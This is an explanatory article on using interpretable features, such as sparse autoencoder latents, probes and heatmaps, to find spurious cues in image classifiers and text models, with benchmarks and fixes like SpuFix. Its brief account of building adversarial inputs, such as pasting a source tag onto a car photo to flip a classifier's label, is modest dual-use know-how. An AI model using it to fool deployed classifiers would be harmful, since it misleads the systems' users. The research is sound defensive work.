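# Using a network's interpretable features to debug it, find spurious cues and build adversarial inputs

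## Features, spurious cues and adversarial examples

An interpretable feature is a property of the input that a trained neural network represents internally and that people can recognise and name, such as a curve in a photograph, the colour of a bird's plumage or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Engineers study these features to learn what a model's answer depended on. Sometimes the answer depended on the wrong thing, such as a watermark that happened to appear on the training photographs of one class. Someone who knows about the watermark can repair the model, but can also fool it by adding the watermark to other pictures. Researchers have studied features in these ways in image classifiers, vision-language models (which relate pictures to text) and language models.

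### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer of $d$ neurons therefore produces a vector of $d$ activations, which is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The last layer of an image classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. Transformers, the design used in today's language models and many image models, keep a separate activation vector for each token of a text (a word or part of a word) or each small patch of an image.

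A direction in this space is a list of $d$ numbers $w_1, \dots, w_d$, one for each neuron. The dot product $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$ measures how strongly an activation vector $x$ points that way. A single neuron is the special case in which one of the numbers is 1 and the others are 0. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) allows a feature to be any direction, not only a single neuron. If two features with directions $w_a$ and $w_b$ are present with strengths 3 and 1, they contribute $3w_a + w_b$ to the activations. Part of its evidence comes from the vectors that language software assigns to words, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this picture as an approximation that holds in some settings, because other researchers have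 found representations that a single direction describes badly.

Individual neurons are the obvious place to look first for interpretable features, and sometimes that works. In the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, many neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. Elhage and colleagues write that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

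The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Several features can share the same neurons because most features are absent from any given input. Few sentences contain a date, for example, and fewer still contain both a date and a line of code. Sharing causes interference: when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it look faintly active too. This does little harm if the features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks with five features and only two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when all five were always present, but it stored all five when each was absent from nine inputs in ten. It is less certain that superposition explains polysemantic neurons in large language models. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis,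 and they cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### How researchers obtain features they can name

The oldest method is to run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate a chosen neuron most strongly. If the top twenty are all pictures of dog snouts, "dog snout" is a reasonable first guess at what the neuron detects. Feature visualisation instead creates an image by optimisation. It starts from random noise, computes which small change to each pixel would raise the neuron's activation, makes those changes, and repeats until the image activates the neuron strongly. Both techniques also work for any direction in activation space. Similar early visualisation work by Zeiler and Fergus (2014) found that the first layers of an image classifier detected edges and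 that deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. The synthetic images can be unrealistic or misleading, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) points out, and looking at them cannot establish that the feature affects what the model does.

To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property, such as a sentence being in the past tense, and collects inputs with and without it. The researcher then records the model's activations on these inputs and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is usually logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the property is present as $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the activation vector and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ and leaves the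 model unchanged. Probes take little compute to train and suit an engineer who already suspects a particular cue, but they find only properties that someone chose to test. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that this does not show how the model uses the information.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither labels nor clean neurons. It is a second, much simpler network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is a latent, and researchers treat latents as candidate features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder followed by a decoder:

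$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector, with $d$ entries, and $z$ lists the activations of the $n$ latents, with $n$ larger than $d$ and often very much larger. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of weights with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and its row $i$ determines what latent $i$ reacts to. $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $d$ rows and $n$ columns, and its column $i$ is the direction that latent $i$ stands for. The vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned constants, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. (Some SAEs, among them the one in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), skip the subtraction in the encoder.) Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make this loss small:

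$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The other is the sparsity term, where $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all the latent activations and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The aim is to keep the number of active latents small, but that number doesn't change when an activation changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The sum of absolute values is an imperfect substitute. It pushes every activation towards zero, including those of latents that should be strongly active. Training could also reduce the sum without increasing sparsity, by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to match, so designers usually fix the length of those columns at 1.

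Gao and colleagues set the number of active latents directly instead of using a stand-in for it. Their encoder is $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$, where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. According to Barez and colleagues, commonly reported values of $k$ range from 32 to 150.

These dictionaries can be very large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production language models. The largest had 33,554,432 latents, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on a token, less than one in 100,000. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so a good part of what the model computes may fall outside the dictionary. SAE training doesn't name the latents,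 so researchers read each latent's top-activating examples, or have a language model read them and propose a description.

### Spurious cues and how they become attacks

A spurious cue, also called a shortcut, is a property that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. Relying on such cues is also called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to subtle facial expressions of the people asking the questions, and could not answer when he did not see a human face.

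Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two image classifiers trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both scored well on the test set. For one of them, a Fisher-vector model (an older design, not a deep network), the researchers computed which pixels contributed most to the answer "horse". In some photographs, these pixels were in the lower left corner, on a small tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut out the tag, the model's "horse" score dropped sharply, and when they pasted one onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

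The deep network in the same comparison did not rely on the tag, and its answers barely changed without it. But the software had filled in the borders of photographs to make them square, and on aeroplane pictures the filling was mostly plain blue sky. The network had learned to use this filling as a sign of an aeroplane. High test accuracy hid both faults, presumably because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same quirks.

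Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a melanoma-detecting network on three sets of 130 skin lesion images each. According to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019), surgical ink on the skin raised the network's melanoma scores and made it flag more harmless moles as cancer. A likely reason is that doctors mark the lesions that worry them, so the training images would have paired ink with melanoma.

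An adversarial example is an input that someone builds or chooses to make a model give a wrong answer. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines it more narrowly as an ordinary input that an attacker has modified so that it stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. It calls the use of such inputs against a deployed model an evasion attack. An attacker with full knowledge of the model (the white-box case) can use a method much like feature visualisation, computing for every pixel which small change would raise the logit of the wrong class. These changes can be too faint for people to see. The Ferrari with the tag is a cruder adversarial example. Someone with an image editor who knows that this classifier associates tags with horses can make it without access to the model's weights.

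### Forming a hypothesis and testing it

Lapuschkin and colleagues' work on the horse tag follows the same procedure as nearly every use of features, whether to repair a model or to attack it. The researcher looks inside the model, or at a map of what contributed to its answer, and hypothesizes that the model treats a certain property as evidence for a certain answer. The researcher then changes that property and checks whether the answer changes as predicted.

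The hypothesis needs the test because plausible labels are easy to find. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word *stop*" covers everything the feature fires on, so it scores well on a method that mostly checks coverage, but it wrongly predicts that the feature fires on every other use of the word. A label can also be based on too few images. Stevens and colleagues found a latent in CLIP, a model trained on images together with text, that fired on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then searched for a counterpart in DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, and found a latent that also fired on the Brazilian images, but the images that activated it most in a large general collection were of lamps.

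Even an accurate label describes only when a feature is active, not whether that activity has any effect. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for lying and deception, but warned against reading much into their existence, since a model can represent lies without telling any. For each feature, they tried to establish separately that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. The first claim is only partly true of their Golden Gate Bridge feature. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, but it also activates more weakly on similar bridges and other monuments.

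Tests come in two forms. One changes the input, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag or pasted it in. The other leaves the input alone and changes the feature inside the model. The commonest such change is ablation, which sets a feature or component to zero, or to its average over many inputs, to see what happens to the output. Stevens and colleagues spell out how to do this with an SAE. They encode the activations $x$ into latents $z$, compute the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and record the error $e = x - \hat{x}$. They then change the chosen entries of $z$, decode the result, add $e$ back, and let the rest of the model run on the altered activations. Adding back the error matters because the SAE misses part of what is in $x$, and without it a changed output might reflect the SAE's omissions and have nothing to do with the edit. If the edit sets latent $i$ to zero, everything else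 cancels and the new activations are simply

$$x' = x - z_i w_i$$

where $z_i$ is the latent's activation and $w_i$ its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. In a system that labels each region of a scene, suppressing the latents for "sand" or "grass" in this way removed that concept and preserved the other elements of the scene.

Editing an image and ablating a latent have different limitations. Pasting a tag onto a car shows that the tag affects the answer, but the tag also covers part of the image, and the test doesn't identify which internal feature carried the effect. Ablating a latent shows that its direction matters, but is weak evidence that its label is right. If a latent labelled "horse" actually responds to source tags, ablating it would still lower the "horse" score. Testing the latent on photographs of horses without tags, and of tags without horses, would expose the mistake. If an ablation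 changes nothing, the feature may be irrelevant, or the model may still be using the cue through a direction that nobody has found. Barez and colleagues caution that any direction found for a concept may be only one of several that represent it.

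## Finding spurious cues in image classifiers

Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed the horse tag while looking at heatmaps, which colour each pixel of a photograph by how much it contributed to the classifier's answer. Nobody can inspect a heatmap for every photograph in a large collection. ImageNet, which researchers use to train and compare most image classifiers, has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training photographs each. Researchers have therefore tried to leave the sorting to software and ask people only a few short questions per class.

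### Grouping heatmaps

An early attempt was SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), by the same group. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and gives each pixel $p$ a share $R_p$ of the class score $f(x)$, so that $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. SpRAy computes a heatmap of these shares for every photograph of a class and groups similar heatmaps. A person then looks at a few heatmaps from each group.

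The horse classifier's heatmaps fell into four groups. In one, the relevant pixels lay on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other things that go with riding. In the other two, they lay on the source tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. SpRAy also exposed the blue border filling on the aeroplane photographs, which the researchers had missed when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) first describes a check on coloured handwritten digits with a planted cue. The heatmaps split clearly in the networks that had learned the cue. The paper then applies SpRAy to ImageNet.

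The tag formed two groups, which suggests that SpRAy treats heatmaps as similar when the relevant pixels lie in similar places. It should therefore work best for cues that appear in about the same place in each image, and less well for something like a bird feeder, which can hang anywhere in the picture.

### From a class to a suspect

A feature in an image classifier can respond to a bird feeder anywhere in a photograph. To find such features, researchers can choose a class, such as "hummingbird", and rank the features by how much each one raises that class's logit. For each of the top few, they show a person the photographs that activate it most, with the responsible pixels highlighted. The person judges whether the feature responds to the bird or to something beside it. If it seems to respond to a feeder, the researchers test whether feeders change the classifier's answer.

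The ranking is simple because the last step of most classifiers is a weighted sum. For class $k$ and image $x$, the logit is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

where $\phi_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the layer just before the logits, $w_{kj}$ is its weight for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. The product $w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)$ is exactly what neuron $j$ adds to the logit. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, has 2,048 neurons in this layer, and all 1,000 classes share them.

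The two largest studies of this kind on ImageNet both looked for features in a robust network, which is one trained on images altered to fool it. Optimising an image to activate a neuron produces recognisable shapes in a robust network, but in an ordinary one it tends to produce noise that people can't interpret. Robust networks are less accurate, though. One of the robust ResNet-50s classified 57.4% of ImageNet's test images correctly, against 81.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Few people would deploy the robust network, so both studies also had to check whether the cues they found in it affect ordinary classifiers.

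### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, ranked single neurons. For each class, they took the training images that the robust network assigned to it, averaged each neuron's activation over them, and multiplied the average by the neuron's weight:

$$\text{importance}_{k,j} = w_{kj}\,\bar{\phi}_j^{(k)}$$

They kept the five most important neurons per class. An earlier method ranked neurons by how well they predicted the classifier's mistakes, but that ranking overlooks cues that, like the horse tag, usually lead to the right answer.

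Five crowdworkers judged each neuron. They saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps, and versions of the images optimised to activate the neuron more strongly. The optimised versions helped when a heatmap covered several things. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the optimised image showed that the neuron responded to the wires. The workers decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The researchers labelled the neuron core for that class if most workers chose the main object, and spurious otherwise.

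The study examined five neurons for each of 232 classes, or 1,160 class-neuron pairs. The classes were chosen mostly because classifiers did especially well or badly on them. Workers judged 160 of the pairs spurious, across 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. Spurious neurons were more common among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, so examining more neurons per class would probably have revealed more spurious ones.

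*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of 5,000 class-neuron pairs spurious, across 357 classes. The same neuron can be spurious for one class and core for another. For example, one that seems to respond to mountains was spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", but core for "valley" and "volcano".

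Each label was based on only five images, so the researchers checked whether the neuron responded to the same thing across the class's 260 most activating training images. A majority of workers agreed that it did for 96.5% of core pairs but only 86.8% of spurious pairs. So about one in eight spurious labels is based on a neuron that does not clearly track a single cue.

### Adding noise to the suspect

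To test a suspect, Singla and Feizi used the neuron's heatmap as a mask $m$, with values near 1 where the neuron was most active and near 0 elsewhere. They added random noise $z$ in proportion to the mask:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a person can still see what is in the picture. If accuracy falls, the classifier was using that region. The researchers added noise instead of blacking out the region because classifiers have not trained on pictures with blacked-out parts and might fail on them for that reason alone.

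The clearest case was "drake", the male duck. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the drake photographs. Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, cut its accuracy by at least 41.5%. Adding noise to any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, cut it by at most 4.6%. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some core region did. This criterion is lenient because a single badly placed core mask could satisfy it.

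Noise on spurious regions reduced the accuracy of four ordinary classifiers about as much as noise on core regions did, averaged over classes. Singla and Feizi concluded that the classifiers did not distinguish between the two kinds of region. In the follow-up paper, Singla and colleagues questioned this conclusion because the two averages came from different sets of images and the core and spurious masks often overlapped, so noise meant for the background also fell on the object. They therefore enlarged the core masks, treated everything outside them as spurious, and used the same images for both measurements. They defined core accuracy ($a_C$) as accuracy with noise outside the object, and spurious accuracy ($a_S$) as accuracy with noise on the object.

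A classifier that noise hardly affects scores high on both, whatever it relies on. To correct for this, they divided the gap by the largest gap possible at the classifier's average accuracy under noise, $\bar a = (a_C + a_S)/2$:

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

With the repaired masks, a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way had an accuracy of 52.0% when noise was added around the object (core accuracy) and 12.1% when it was added on the object (spurious accuracy). This gives a relative core sensitivity (RCS) of about 0.62. Noise on the object does far more damage, so this network clearly distinguishes the object from its surroundings.

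The researchers compared 42 classifiers. Convolutional networks had an average RCS of 0.41, compared with 0.23 for transformers. CLIP transformers used without further training on ImageNet scored lowest. Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. Ordinary accuracy didn't reveal such differences. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 were within 0.4 points of each other on clean images but more than 9 points apart in core accuracy.

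The masks can also guide training. When the researchers added noise outside the object in randomly chosen training batches and penalised the ResNet-50 for being sensitive to those pixels, its core accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, and its accuracy on clean images did not fall.

### Neural PCA components

Many contextual cues are harmless. People also use water as a hint that a distant bird is a duck. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for harmful spurious features, which they define as those that trigger the class by themselves. For example, a classifier might label an image of a feeder "hummingbird" even though no bird is visible.

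They also replaced single neurons with directions. For each image, they listed the contributions of all neurons to the logit of class $k$, $\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to these lists over all training images of the class. PCA finds directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Because the directions together span the whole space, the logit splits exactly into one term per direction:

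$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}, \qquad \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = s_l\; v_l \cdot \big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big)$$

The dot product measures how far the image lies from the class average $\bar\psi_k$ along direction $v_l$. Multiplying by $s_l$, the sum of the entries of $v_l$, converts that distance into a contribution to the logit.

It matters that the PCA components are at right angles to each other, because the most important neurons for a class are often near-duplicates. Neuhaus and colleagues examined the Salient ImageNet neurons and found that three of the five for "badger" had exactly the same five top images. For "groom", four neurons responded to similar images, yet crowdworkers had labeled three of them spurious and one core. PCA components capture more varied groups of images. For "hummingbird", one component responded to the feeder, which appears in 15% of the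 class's training images, while none of the five neurons did.

To judge whether a component was harmful, the researchers started from a plain grey image and optimised it to raise $\alpha_l^{(k)}$. If a feeder appeared without a bird and the network classified the image as "hummingbird" with high confidence, the feeder alone was probably enough to produce that label. They made such images for the 128 components with the largest variance and kept the ten that the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. One researcher then inspected these ten with their top training photographs and heatmaps, which took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 of 337 components, in 233 classes.

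This is fewer than the 630 pairs in Salient ImageNet, because the criteria were stricter. But the team later selected 100 classes with harmful cues for a benchmark, and Salient ImageNet had listed no spurious features for 46 of them. That figure overstates the advantage of PCA, because the team chose the classes from its own findings and had examined ten components per class, compared with five neurons per class in the earlier work.

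### Photographs of the cue alone

To test the suspected cues, Neuhaus and colleagues searched for real photographs that showed a cue without its object. They sorted the nine million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection, by $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ and looked through the top of the list. Four ImageNet classifiers, three of them not robust, labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeder photographs showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class, but the classifiers still predicted "hummingbird".

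The team built Spurious ImageNet from such pictures, with 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. Two people confirmed that each photograph showed the cue and not the object. A classifier's score for a class is the AUC, the chance that it assigns that class a higher probability for a random test photograph of the object than for a random photograph of the cue alone. A classifier that ignored the cue should score 1. The robust ResNet-50 averaged 0.630 over the 100 classes. It scored only 0.279 for "flagpole", so it usually assigned that class a higher probability for a flag without a pole than for a photograph labelled as a flagpole.

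Ordinary classifiers did better, but none trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes averaged above 0.882. Training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, helped. It raised the score of ViT-B, a vision transformer, from 0.850 to 0.917. A likely reason is that the larger collection has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a classifier learns to tell them apart from flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas.

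A high AUC can hide a serious fault because it only compares probabilities. One strong classifier scored 0.93 for "quill", yet it labelled more than 70% of the photographs that showed only handwriting as "quill". For "puck", its AUC was 0.69, and it labelled all 75 photographs as "puck". The puck is very small in the training pictures, when it is visible at all, so Neuhaus and colleagues think the classifiers never learned it and recognise ice hockey players and the rink instead.

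### SpuFix

Since the logit is a sum of components, the team could remove a harmful one without retraining. Their correction, SpuFix, subtracts the positive contributions of the set $S_k$ of components marked as spurious for class $k$:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\,0\}$$

The components measure deviations from the class average, so SpuFix removes only the part of the cue's effect above that average. To correct a different classifier, the team found the direction in its last layer that best tracks $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ over the class's training images, and removed that direction's positive contribution in the same way.

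| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy with SpuFix | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| BEiT-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 88.6% | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |

The robust ResNet-50, in which the team had found the components, gained the most. Its score for "flagpole" rose from 0.279 to 0.819. The other classifiers' gains were consistent but mostly small, so the transferred directions probably capture only part of what they use.

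The team had used the same numbers $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ to select the benchmark photographs and to make the correction, which could make SpuFix look more effective than it is. They therefore collected ten new photographs each of feeders, canal buildings (the cue for "gondola") and American flags, without using a classifier. The robust network mistook 6, 8 and 7 of them, respectively, for the associated class. With SpuFix, it mistook 3, 4 and 0. The sample is small, but the improvement doesn't seem to be an artefact of how the team selected the benchmark photographs.

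### What each test can miss

The noise test measures how much a classifier relies on a region when the object is also in the picture. It needs a good mask, and the revisions to Salient ImageNet show how much the result can change with the masks. The test can also miss a harmful cue. If a photograph shows both a hummingbird and a feeder, the bird may be enough for the right answer. Adding noise to the feeder then changes nothing, even though the classifier would also label a feeder alone "hummingbird".

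Photographs of the cue alone reveal this fault without artificial noise. But they miss cues that a classifier needs but that aren't enough by themselves to trigger the class. For example, a classifier that relies on grass might fail to recognize cows at the beach, yet never label an empty meadow as a cow. The method also depends on finding the photographs. OpenImages had few hummingbird feeders, so the team had to search Flickr for more. Spurious ImageNet contains only pictures that at least two of four reference classifiers got wrong, so its scores are useful for comparing classifiers but don't estimate how often a classifier mistakes feeders for hummingbirds in general.

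On both benchmarks, adversarially trained ResNets depend more on spurious cues than ordinary ones, though both studies found their cues in robust networks, which may bias the comparison. The results for transformers differ. Transformers did clearly worse than convolutional networks in the noise test, but Neuhaus and colleagues saw no clear trend across architectures. CLIP transformers came last in the noise test, while CLIP transformers with further training on ImageNet scored up to 0.912 on Spurious ImageNet. A claim that one architecture relies less on spurious cues should therefore name the test used.

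An engineer can also alter the suspected attribute in a synthetic image. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) did this in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code $z$ and rebuilds the image from it. They shifted the code in the direction that lowers one classifier's score and rebuilt a plausible image with less of whatever that classifier had been using. They then ran other classifiers on the new image. If lowering the "pointy nose" score also lowers the "smiling" score, the two classifiers probably share a feature.

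They first tested the method on a fault they had introduced themselves, adding 0.3 times an "arched eyebrows" score to a "smiling" classifier. In one example image, this raised the ratio of the change in "arched eyebrows" to the change in "smiling" from 0.01 to 0.97. Among classifiers of celebrity faces, "male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in both the training labels and the predictions, but their classifiers shared little. The "pointy nose" and "smiling" classifiers did share features, although those labels were only weakly related. A correlation in the training data is therefore a reason to test a cue, but doesn't establish that the classifier uses it. The method requires a separate classifier for every attribute of interest and an autoencoder that can draw the cue.

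### Medical images

Hospital images carry many marks unrelated to the patient's body, like the surgical ink that misled the melanoma network. Singla and colleagues cite two cases from chest X-rays. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to detect pneumonia could identify an image's hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token that the hospital placed on the scan. They also found that it did poorly on images from new hospitals. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues found that a network for detecting COVID-19 relied on text markers printed on the image.

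Few crowdworkers could judge whether a feature of a knee X-ray is a sign of the disease, and doctors have little time to review heatmaps. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) gives most of this work to GPT-4o, a model that reads both text and images. A human expert writes one description per class of what matters for the diagnosis. The method selects the training images on which the classifier is most certain, on the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn and make a classifier confident. It computes a heatmap for each image and clusters the regions that raised the classifier's score. GPT-4o compares each cluster with the expert's description and labels it relevant or irrelevant. In one knee X-ray, the classifier had relied on a hospital tag in the bottom left corner. Further training then penalises the classifier for reacting to the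 regions labelled irrelevant.

Koebler and colleagues report that this reduces dependence on spurious features without image-by-image feedback from experts, but the result then depends on GPT-4o's reading of X-rays. A tag in the corner is easy to rule out, but a cue that overlaps the joint would be much harder, both for the model and for any method that sorts regions into relevant and irrelevant.

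### Cues that nobody can see

Every method so far relies on cues that have a location in the image, and Singla and Feizi acknowledge that theirs may miss signals that don't. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies one such signal, the traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. JPEG compression, for instance, discards more detail at lower quality settings. People rarely notice the difference, but a probe trained on a network's activations can often predict the setting, and even the make of the camera.

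These traces can become cues because different things tend to be photographed differently. In a large set of captioned web images, pictures of football had longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. In ImageNet, JPEG settings are weakly associated with the class labels. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, the researchers measured an association of 0.047 for the 1,000-class version and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k.

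JPEG compression affects the whole image, leaving no single region to cover with noise, so the researchers tested whether networks relied on it by recompressing images. They classified each test image by its nearest neighbours, the training images with the most similar activations. In one run, the test image shared its JPEG settings with the training images of its own class, and in another with those of all other classes. A network that ignored the settings would do equally well in both runs, but the tested networks did not, and the gap was larger for those trained on ImageNet-21k than for those trained on the smaller version. In Neuhaus and colleagues' benchmark, training on ImageNet-21k had reduced dependence on feeders and flags, so more data can make networks rely less on visible cues but more on invisible ones.

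The controlled experiment is better evidence because two collections differ in many ways. The researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and recompressed the training images, giving each image its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random one otherwise. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each version. When $p$ was zero, a probe could barely predict the JPEG setting from the network's activations. As $p$ rose, the probe became more accurate and the settings interfered more with recognition. At high values of $p$, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images with the same link between class and JPEG setting. A test set from the same source as the training data would therefore not have revealed the fault. Probes for resizing, camera make and aperture also improved, although only JPEG settings had been linked to the classes, so the network seems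 to have become more sensitive to low-level traces in general.

DINO and DINOv2, which learn from images without labels or captions, were less sensitive than networks trained with them, but not immune. They learn to match altered views of the same photograph, which all come from the same camera. The alterations can help, though. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on labelled images and added the colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion used for DINOv2, its sensitivity to both camera and processing traces fell sharply. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, rose from 26.4% to 30.0%.

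## Finding spurious cues in text data and language models

A spurious cue in text can be a stock phrase, a tone or the last punctuation mark, and people can read thousands of examples without noticing it. Keyword searches and probes find only cues that someone already suspects. SAEs may help because their latents provide tens of thousands of candidate properties that nobody had to name in advance.

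### A table of named properties

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, turn a text collection into a table with one row per document and one column per latent. They run each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and pass its activations to an SAE with 65,536 latents. This gives every latent one activation per token, and they keep the largest:

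$$\tilde{v}_i = \max_t \, z_{t,i}$$

where $z_{t,i}$ is the activation of latent $i$ on token $t$. For most searches they then reduce each entry to a yes or no, depending on whether the latent was active in the document. The column names come from a language model, which reads ten passages that activate the latent and ten that don't, and describes the difference.

The model that reads the documents doesn't have to be the one that wrote them or the one that will be trained on them, because it only annotates the text. But the table has no columns for properties the SAE didn't learn, and some of the column names are wrong.

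The simplest use of the table is to compare two groups of documents. For each latent, the researchers subtract the share of documents that activate it in one group from the share in the other. If the groups are the two classes of a labelled dataset, the latents with the largest differences represent properties that correlate with the label, and any properties unrelated to the task may be spurious cues. The groups can also be two models' answers to the same prompts. Jiang and colleagues compared the chat model Vicuna-7B with LLaVA-Next, which had further training to handle images. The share of answers containing stray phrases with words such as "nobody" or "everybody" was 8.6 percentage points higher for LLaVA-Next.

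The researchers also had a language model read the answers and propose differences. The differences found using the SAE were larger on average, and the whole SAE procedure used two to eight times fewer tokens. The reduction was greatest when they compared many models, because they could reuse the table, while the language model had to read the answers again for each comparison.

### Properties that occur together

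Without labels, researchers can compare the columns with each other. Jiang and colleagues score each pair of latents by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

$P(i)$ is the share of documents in which latent $i$ is active, and $P(i,j)$ is the share in which latents $i$ and $j$ are both active. The NPMI is 0 if the two occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose each of two properties appears in 1% of documents. By chance, one document in 10,000 would have both. If half the documents with one property also have the other, the two occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts, and the NPMI is about 0.74.

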